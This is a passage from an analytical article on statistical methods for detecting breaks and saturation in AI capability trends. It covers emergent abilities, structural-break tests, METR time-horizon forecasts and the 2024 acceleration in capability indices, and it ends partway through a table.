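Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to make this mechanism easier to form. The improvement came earlier in deeper models, and it appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never show it. This is good evidence that the mechanism caused the improvement.

A model's behavior can also change suddenly while its internal workings change gradually. In other controlled experiments, many attention heads developed the same function gradually, but their combined effect was sharp. Small models trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) can memorize their training examples, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then quickly master them. Measurements of these models' internals show that the general solution grows throughout the plateau.

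More recent evidence points to hidden preparation in language models too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study of factual learning in which the circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, just before it improved rapidly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They found that its output shifted abruptly from fragments to coherent words, though the loss curves didn't show the change. They took this as evidence that such shifts don't require large models.

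That result is weaker than the induction-head work. A word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so steady progress on single letters could produce a similar jump. Hong and Hong's other statistics, such as average word length, also describe finished words rather than the model's internal workings. The study covered only one small model.

### The dispute in 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In November, Barez and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism.

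Large surveys of models provide some support for the skeptics. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But averaging over so many models could hide jumps. If each model family jumps at a different size, because of its training data or chance, the combined curve will be smooth.

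Other researchers want to stop judging emergence by score curves. Berti and colleagues adopt a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who call a behavior emergent only if a compact internal mechanism explains it without reference to individual weights. Most of the 137 listed abilities haven't been tested against that standard. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) makes a related philosophical argument that emergence comes from the interactions of a network's many simple parts, and that people debating metrics and loss thresholds overlook this. Under such definitions, an emergent ability could improve smoothly, so forecasters couldn't tell from the label whether to expect a jump.

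### Predicting a jump

Even a sharp rise in a score can be predictable. If exact-match scoring is the cause, a forecaster can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones, and raise the result to the power of the answer length. Measuring low success rates directly also works, but it takes many test questions. At a success rate of 0.1%, a test needs about 10,000 questions to yield ten correct answers.

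A jump is harder to forecast if it happens at a threshold in loss. Scaling laws can predict when a larger model will reach a loss of 2.2, but nobody would know that 2.2 mattered until some model had crossed it. If the outcome depends on the random seed, even perfect knowledge of the trend gives only a probability of success at each model size.

Fine-tuning can reveal some thresholds early. Snell and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how far the point of emergence moved as they added training examples. They could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Because training compute is growing fivefold a year, this gives about ten months' warning.

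Signs inside a model might give earlier warning, since some mechanisms form before the behavior changes. But in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers identified the mechanism in the finished model and then looked for it in earlier saved versions. This is much easier than recognizing the mechanism before anyone knows what the model will learn to do.

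## Testing whether a trend has broken

Forecasters can predict few jumps in advance, so much of the argument is about whether a trend has already broken. The usual tool is piecewise regression, which fits one straight line before some date and another after it. It always returns a break date, even if the trend never changed, so the hard part is deciding whether the break is real.

### Searching for the date

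A basic search has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate date with at least a few models on each side.
2. Fit a straight line to each side by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
3. Add up the squared errors from both sides.
4. Repeat for every candidate date and keep the one with the smallest total.
5. Compare the result with a single straight line, after a penalty for the extra adjustable numbers.

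The penalty is necessary because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, SSE is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of adjustable parameters, including the date. As with AIC, lower is better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little.

Suppose an index, measured every half-year from year 0, has the values 101, 104, 111, 114, 121, 129, 141 and 149. The underlying trend has a real kink at year 2, where its rise per half-year goes from 5 points to 10. Each value is one point off the trend, alternately too high and too low.

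| Fitted shape | Adjustable numbers | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 69.3 | 21.4 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Two separate lines | 5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The best fit has two lines that meet at about year 1.8, with slopes of 9.2 and 19.2 points a year, which is close to the truth. Its BIC is far better than the single line's but only 1.3 better than the quadratic's, so even with such small errors, we can't tell from these eight values whether the slope changed suddenly or gradually.

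The search also shows how precisely the data determine the break date. The squared error rises from 6.4 to 9.5 if the split moves one reading earlier, and to 7.5 if it moves one later, so neighboring dates fit almost as well. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends plotting the squared error against the candidate date. For the variability of US economic growth, this plot has a sharp V at the end of 1983, a sign of a single strong break. For an equation that forecasts growth, the plot is lowest at the end of 1980, but the minimum is poorly defined, which suggests a weak break or none. One standard method gives a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982 for that date, and another gives 1981 to 2011.

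### Why searching invalidates the ordinary test

An analyst who names the date in advance can use the Chow test. It compares the squared error of one line, SSE₀, with that of two separate lines, SSE₁:

F = ((SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k) / (SSE₁/(n − m))

Here k is the number of coefficients that may change (two if both level and slope can change), and m is the total number of coefficients in the two lines (four). In the example, F is 19.7. If the errors are independent and the break date was fixed beforehand, chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time.

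A search for the break date reports the largest F among all the candidate dates, so a high F is much more likely to arise by chance than it would be at any single date. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the formal reason the usual distribution fails, which is that the break date exists only under the alternative hypothesis, that a break occurred.

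Andrews worked out how high the largest value must be. The next table shows the 5% thresholds from a later correction (Andrews, 2003). They apply to a statistic roughly equal to k times F.

| What may change | Date fixed at the midpoint | Date searched over the middle 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| Level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 |

Chance would produce a value of at least 11.72 about once in 350 tries if the analyst fixes the break date in advance, but once in 20 if the analyst searches for the date. Looking at a chart to see where it seems to turn, then running a Chow test at that date, also counts as searching.

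Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that even when an analyst names the break date in advance, a significant result may come from a change at another date. For example, a test for a break at the release of the first reasoning model could produce a high F-statistic because of a change six months earlier.

Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide for trends over time, because they assume a large sample and explanatory variables whose statistical properties stay constant. Calendar time violates the second assumption. Boldea and Hall recommend always simulating the threshold instead, using a bootstrap. The analyst fits a single line, multiplies each error at random by +1 or −1, and adds the errors back to the line to produce artificial data with realistic noise and no break. The analyst then runs the entire search on these data, repeats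 the process several hundred times, and counts how often the artificial data give a result as extreme as the real one.

In Hansen's growth equation, the searched statistic was 27. The probability of such a value was 0.8% under the published distribution but 10.6% under the bootstrap, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant. Hansen had about 200 quarters of data, while a frontier series in AI often has 20 models or fewer.

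A trend can also break more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard procedure, which tests for one break against none, then two against one, and so on until a test finds no further break. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so for up to five breaks, Boldea and Hall suggest requiring significance at the 1% level each time, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to about 5%.

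### Smooth bends that pass for kinks

The thresholds so far apply to tests that compare a break with a single straight line. If the true trend is a smooth curve, such a test will correctly reject the straight line even though the trend has no break.

Take y = t² from t = 0 to t = 4. Its slope rises steadily, and there is no date at which anything changes. But separate least-squares lines through the two halves are

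- from 0 to 2: y = 2t − 0.67
- from 2 to 4: y = 6t − 8.67

A smooth curve can easily be mistaken for a trend with a break. If y = t² from t = 0 to t = 4, the best-fitting lines for the two halves have slopes of 2 and 6 and meet at t = 2. Together they explain 99.6% of the variation in y, compared with 94% for a single line, and their typical error is only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 16. It is just as easy to mistake a real break for a smooth curve. If a trend really does change slope from 2 to 6 at t = 2, the best quadratic also has a typical error of only about 0.3.

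New data can expose the false kink because its date will shift, while a real kink would stay where it was. If the curve continues to t = 6, the best date moves from 2 to 3, and the slopes before and after it become 3 and 9. An analyst who repeated the search every year would keep reporting a threefold acceleration, each time at a later date.

A fair test for a break also fits smooth curves to the data, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight candidate shapes. If a curve with no break date fits as well as two straight lines, the data may still show an acceleration, but they don't show that it was sudden or when it happened.

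The choice of measure can also change a trend's slope. Because METR's tasks barely get harder for AI models as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian consider a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, their time horizon would rise faster within the easy range and more slowly after it. A break test could correctly detect both changes of slope in the plotted data even though the pace of improvement had stayed the same.

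In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They measured each model by its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model reaches a given score with half the computing time a human expert needs. They then fitted separate exponential trends to the frontier models before and after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the release and every 3 months afterward (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

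In the same runs, the models' final scores relative to the expert's showed no acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. A smooth, fixed conversion between the two measures couldn't produce a kink in only one of them, so the conversion may itself have a kink or may have changed over time. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date, so the reference changes over time. They link the references to put all the results on one scale, but an error in a link would distort the trend. Recent models may also have become much quicker at finding good experiments without ending up with much better results. A break test on the compute multiplier alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

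### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues tested a simple method for detecting acceleration on simulated data with a known trend. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, each with results on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose in a straight line and then accelerated, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They then estimated capability from the scores, fitted a line with one break to the estimates for frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

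With moderate noise, this alarm usually detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection speed. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect, and the alarm detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

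This speed comes with frequent false alarms. When the simulated trend never changed, the method still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The high rate is unsurprising, because the procedure compares two noisy slopes at the most favorable date and doesn't test for significance. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On real data, the ratio was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, with the break dated to April 2024.

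How far an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on what they believed before. Assume a 10% prior probability that the rate of progress has doubled, and assume that the alarm detects 90% of real doublings. With the average false-alarm rate, the probability of a real doubling after an alarm is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.21

So an alarm raises the probability of a doubling only from 10% to 21%. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, it would raise it to 42%, and with a rate of 54%, to 16%. Someone who started at 50% would go to 70%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability from 10% to just under 2%.

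Alarms on two independent data sets would raise the probability of a real break from 10% to 38%. But two capability indices usually cover many of the same models and benchmarks, so their errors tend to coincide, and a second alarm adds less than this calculation implies. Repeated checking also raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. If an analyst reruns a test after each new release, the tests share most of their data, so the total risk is lower but still above 5%.

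The simulations also favored the method by having the acceleration begin on a single date. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. A detection time of two to three months means little for a gradual acceleration, because there is no starting date to count from.

### Testing on later data

Another way to guard against a false break is to test whether a curve with the break predicts better than one without it. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted each candidate curve to at least the first four or five models, predicted all the later ones, then added one model to the fitting data and repeated. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. It then left out single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the period, to see whether the ranking changed. A curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one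 of the best.

Testing each fit on later AI models penalizes a curve that bends to fit noise, because the noise won't repeat. But this method is slow to detect a real break. When the fitting data end before the break, a piecewise curve has no second slope to estimate and does no better than a straight line. It can do better only after enough AI models have been released to both fit the new slope and check it. Successive tests also overlap, so a few surprising releases can affect many of the errors.

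### Records are not independent

Most of these tests assume that the errors around the trend are independent, but in a frontier series they usually aren't. Successive record-holders often come from the same company, share a training method and are scored on the same benchmarks, so if one lies above the trend, the next probably does too. A run of several such models can look like a new slope. A bootstrap that randomly flips the signs of the errors doesn't fix this, because it destroys the dependence that the simulation needs to reproduce. Hansen warns that this method requires errors that are uncorrelated over time.

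Using only record scores adds a further distortion. If several equally good models differ in measured score only through random error, the best of two will score about 0.6 standard deviations above the true value on average, and the best of ten about 1.5. If developers go from releasing two such models in a season to releasing ten, the record rises by almost one standard deviation without any progress. An overestimated record also hides later models that are slightly better but measured more accurately, which creates a false plateau after the jump.

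Epoch AI checked its results with three alternatives to the plain list of records. One used only the main numbered releases from three companies. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, either by holding the last record until the next or by drawing a straight line between them. Drawing a line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress merely because there are more points. But it also turns 20 models into a thousand or more daily values, each of which would count as separate evidence in an ordinary significance test. Epoch AI partly avoided this problem by leaving out whole blocks of days.

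### Short histories on either side

A slope estimated from a short period is very uncertain. If there are six evenly spaced records a year, each with an independent random error of 2 points, the standard error of the slope is about 8.5 points a year after six months of data, 2.9 after one year and 1.0 after two.

If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 points a year after two years of data, the estimated difference in rates has a standard error of 8.6 six months after the change, almost as large as the difference itself. After a year, the standard error falls to 3.0, so the difference is 3.3 standard errors. That would be convincing if the date of the break were fixed in advance, but borderline if it were found by searching the data. Ho and colleagues' alarm is much faster, partly because it doesn't require statistical significance.

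The side of the break with less data limits how precisely the difference can be estimated. With only one year of data before the break, the standard error of the difference can't fall below 2.9, however much data comes after it. Epoch AI had about a year of results from before reasoning models on the second version of WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark described earlier, and found no acceleration. It warned that the test had little power to detect any, so the result is weak evidence of steady progress.

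Recent breaks, which matter most for forecasts, are the hardest to test. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the data from the search because the fits there are unreliable. In a four-year series, the search therefore can't detect a break in the last seven months. A test by Andrews compares the trend's errors on the latest few observations with its errors on every earlier stretch of the same length. But with 17 earlier models, there are only 15 stretches of three, so the p-value can change only in steps of about 7 percentage points.

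### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A test for a break doesn't show whether the change is large enough to matter. For steps, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, expresses the size in years of progress at the earlier rate. The formula in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to

size = (new value − last value)/(earlier yearly rate) − years since the last value

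If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. A measure that stalls for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has a jump of zero.

The size of a jump in years of earlier progress depends on the choice of axis, because the axis affects the earlier rate. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, is an example. The winning error rates in 2010, 2011 and 2012 were 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%. In percentage points, the 2012 improvement equaled 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of about 3 years after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 4 years for the logarithm of the error rate and 6 for its reciprocal. Two earlier contests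 are too few to show which of these scales would have made the previous trend straight.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, the choice of axis can determine whether a model appears ahead of or behind the trend. Suppose the best score rises from 73% to 88% in one year and to 98% in the next. In log-odds, the gains are about one unit and then two, so the latest model is one year ahead of the trend set in the first year. In percentage points, the gains are 15 and then 10, so the same model is four months behind. Small jumps are less sensitive to the choice of axis.

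The assumed curve can matter even more. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, whose percentage growth rate rises over time. The choice of data also matters, as the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest still standing. To reduce such ambiguity, AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

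These case studies also suggest how skeptical to be about a claimed jump. Of the 38 technological trends that AI Impacts examined, 32% contained at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress. On average, such jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound. The figures cover jumps, not changes in slope, although the two sometimes occurred together. For instance, after a record-breaking British flight in 1956, growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year.

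## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, but its growth could still slow if developers ran short of chips or ideas. An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, so two people can look at the same chart and disagree about whether growth will stay exponential or level off.

### How near the ceiling has to be

Suppose the best time horizon h follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K:

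h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing h by E gives

h/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − h/K

So the logistic curve lies below its early exponential by exactly the fraction h/K. Its growth rate, r(1 − h/K), is below r by the same fraction. The next table shows the effect when the horizon initially doubles every four months.

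| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall in doublings | Current doubling time | Months since 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.4 months | 0 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 5.3 months | 6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 8 months | 13 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 16 months | 19 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 40 months | 25 |

According to a note written for METR, the error bars on a horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling. An S-curve falls that far below its early exponential only when the horizon has reached half the ceiling. Combining several models reduces the error, but the analyst also has to estimate the early exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower estimated growth rate can hide a small shortfall.

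Estimates of the ceiling are even less reliable, because the ceiling K equals the model's horizon h divided by its fractional shortfall from the exponential. If a model with a two-hour horizon falls 5% short, the implied ceiling is 40 hours. A 10% shortfall implies a ceiling of 20 hours, and no shortfall implies no ceiling. METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve: this sensitivity and the lack of any sign that growth in horizons was slowing.

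### An inflection dated to June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a slowdown was already visible. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit to their earlier data put the inflection far in the future.

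Since a curve can't show why growth would slow, Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ scale their contributions, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were running out by late 2024, and the rapid early growth of reasoning kept the overall trend going. The fitted base curve inflects on November 21, 2024, and the fitted reasoning curve on June 6, 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

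Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the horizons, apparently in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root | What the fit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 | Horizons in raw time |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 | Successes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 | Successes and failures on tasks |
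| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Successes and failures on tasks |

The single S-curve's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it is the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimizing this error. The product of two exponentials in the last row includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, with γ₂ at zero, so fitting it the same way would have given an error no larger than the plain exponential's. Its error is instead eight times as large, because the fitting procedure optimized a different quantity.

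Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a bolder title, which states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but its abstract gives the same aim.

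### Minutes or doublings

A least-squares fit in raw time gives almost all the weight to the newest models. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. If a curve overestimates both by a factor of two, its squared error is about 17 million times larger for GPT-5. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so both errors equal one doubling and count equally.

Whether to fit the horizon in raw time or its logarithm should depend on how the measurement errors behave. Ordinary least squares works best when the errors are about the same size for every point. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favors fitting the logarithm. In raw time, the least certain points dominate the fit.

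The S-curve's inflection therefore depends mainly on the eight models from o1-preview onward, which appeared over 14 months. Their horizons had also reached a range where METR's original task set had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at the one-to-two-hour tasks but in none of its attempts at the six two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, a handful that happened to suit a model badly could bend the curve.

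A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so the inflection date also implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the frontier models on either side of June 6, 2025: 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

Such a curve fits older models very poorly. If it has a ceiling of 200 minutes and passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, it puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at about 12 seconds. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 about 4 minutes. The error is less than 4 minutes, which barely affects a fit in raw minutes, but it is more than four doublings on METR's logarithmic scale.

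### The forecast against later models

METR published a horizon above the implied ceiling seven weeks before the paper by Ge and colleagues appeared. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this estimate alone couldn't rule out the ceiling.

The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, could be used to distinguish the two curves. The model, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 719 minutes (about 12 hours), more than three times the S-curve's ceiling of 3.7 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above that ceiling. METR had switched to a larger task set in the meantime, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, because its new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old confidence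 intervals.

The difference had grown by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on that month's METR update by Kinniment and colleagues, which found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is more than ten times the ceiling implied by the S-curve.

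The long-run exponential was also too low. Cotra calculated that the pace from 2019 to 2025 would have led to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, which is about one doubling too low, compared with more than three for the S-curve's ceiling.

The version with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to test because it was built to follow METR's exponential until July 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have reached about 5 hours by then, counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or nearly 7, counting from GPT-5. At that point the reasoning curve was near its midpoint and the base curve was well past its own, so the total could do little more than double, to a ceiling of roughly 10 to 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra also seems to have far exceeded that ceiling.

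These results refute the claim that growth in time horizons had passed its inflection in June 2025. They are much weaker evidence about a higher ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 400 hours, or ten working weeks. When the horizon reached 40 hours, it would be only 0.15 doublings below the exponential, or about two weeks of progress, which is too small a gap to detect. Yet the horizon would reach half the ceiling within another year.

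Measurement error on long tasks makes such a ceiling even harder to see. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. Multiplying all of those times by the same factor wouldn't change the growth rate, but errors that increase with task length would. If experts overestimated tasks by a further 20% each time the true length doubled, a horizon that really doubled every 4.5 months would appear to double every 3.6. METR raises a similar worry about the 2025 acceleration in its note on limitations, because most of its longer tasks had no timed human attempts.

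*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far uncertainty in the human completion times could distort METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

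Even if Opus 4.6's estimate were too high by a factor of 2.3, it would still exceed a ceiling of 3.7 hours. Errors in the human times also could not hide a complete halt, because a model that solved no more tasks than its predecessor would not get a noticeably longer horizon on the same task set. Such errors could more realistically hide a gradual slowdown.

The ceiling may also differ between kinds of work. METR's new set includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation for METR's own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use, though the newest models did better than those of a year earlier. METR had too few of these tasks to predict how fast models would improve at them, so we can't tell from the 3.6-month doubling time whether progress on judgment is following the same curve.

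### Four trends that fit the same data

A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows that past data may do little to constrain a forecast. It uses a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible values for each unknown. Like METR's method, the model relates a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, but it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

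The reanalysis then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in hours, because ability is on a logarithmic scale. A quadratic curve accelerates beyond that, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. On data up to GPT-5.2, all four fit almost equally well. Their scores on held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and their probability forecasts were almost equally accurate. But they give very different dates for reaching a 50% success rate on very long tasks.

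| Trend in ability | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

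The power law could curve upward or downward, and the fitted curve went upward, which is evidence against growth that had been slowing steadily. But the saturating curve could still fit, because it can keep rising through the period with data and level off just after it.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out models from before 2024, and guessed that the whole record back to GPT-2 would favor a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The post's author added the older data and found that the scores now differed by only about 3 points. But the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth trend matched well. So a longer history doesn't necessarily make the trend's future shape clearer.

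A second disagreement was about METR's 80% horizons. The reanalysis estimated that they were about ten times too high, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation, since it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The statistician also recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average.

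This dispute is mostly about the level of the horizons, so it does little to separate the four trends. Results from later models should separate them better. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models will reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027. That date is earlier than the entire interval for the linear trend but within the intervals for the quadratic and the power law. It would also be strong evidence against the saturating curve, at least as fitted to the earlier data.

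### How successive S-curves make a steady trend

Even if every individual technique eventually runs out, the overall trend can stay exponential. When techniques multiply the horizon, their contributions in doublings add up:

log₂ h = A₁·σ((t − t₁)/s) + A₂·σ((t − t₂)/s) + …

Each technique i eventually contributes Aᵢ doublings, half of them by time tᵢ, and s determines how long its rise takes.

Suppose each technique adds four doublings to the horizon and takes a year to go from 10% to 90% of its effect, and a new technique reaches its midpoint every year. The horizon then doubles four times a year on average, and the growth rate stays within about 20% of that average. With measurement errors of a factor of two, the trend would look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the midpoints were two years apart, the growth rate would swing between about 0.2 and 2.2 times its average, and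 the chart would show spurts and plateaus.

A smooth trend gives little warning that the supply of techniques has ended. In the one-year example, if the last technique reaches its midpoint in year 4, the gain is still 4.0 doublings in the year centered on year 3 and 3.6 in the year centered on year 4, but only 0.4 in the following year.

Ge and colleagues prove a related theorem about a product of k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. At first every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a factor levels off, the growth rate drops by about 1, and growth stops after the last factor levels off. The product plateaus because the theorem assumes there are only k technologies. On a logarithmic axis, such a product can only slow down, whereas METR's time horizons sped up around 2024. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data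 can speed up, because its factor 1 + γ₂ · reasoning stays near 1 until the reasoning term starts to rise.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether new techniques will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's extrapolation as a bet that they will, and concede that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. Fitting curves to past horizons can't show whether they will continue, because the data don't reflect techniques that nobody has invented yet.

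A middle position is that the current S-curve will end but an older trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster recent pace to developers scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November update does not show that slowdown yet, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year.

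If a slowdown does come, it will be easy to misread. A doubling time that lengthens from 3.6 months to about seven could mean a return to METR's original trend, or it could mean that growth is logistic and has reached half its ceiling. The two would be easier to tell apart a year later, because the original trend would have added 1.7 doublings, while the logistic curve would have added fewer than 0.9 and could never add more than one.

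## The 2024 acceleration in capability indices

The best-documented claim of a break concerns 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterward. It also reported that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The two measures use different tasks and methods, so their agreement looks like good evidence that AI progress sped up, though the main objection is that both may have the same flaw.

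### A kink fitted to 17 records

Epoch AI's data covered 149 models released from December 2021 onward, 17 of which set a record on release. Epoch AI searched 5,000 possible break dates, requiring the two trend lines to meet at the break. When it repeated the search on resampled data, the middle 90% of the estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the middle 90% of the break dates ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

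Epoch AI compared the kink with a single straight line but not with smooth acceleration. The next table adds a quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 records. The last column shows AIC with the standard small-sample correction, which matters with so few points.

| Fitted shape | AIC | BIC | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
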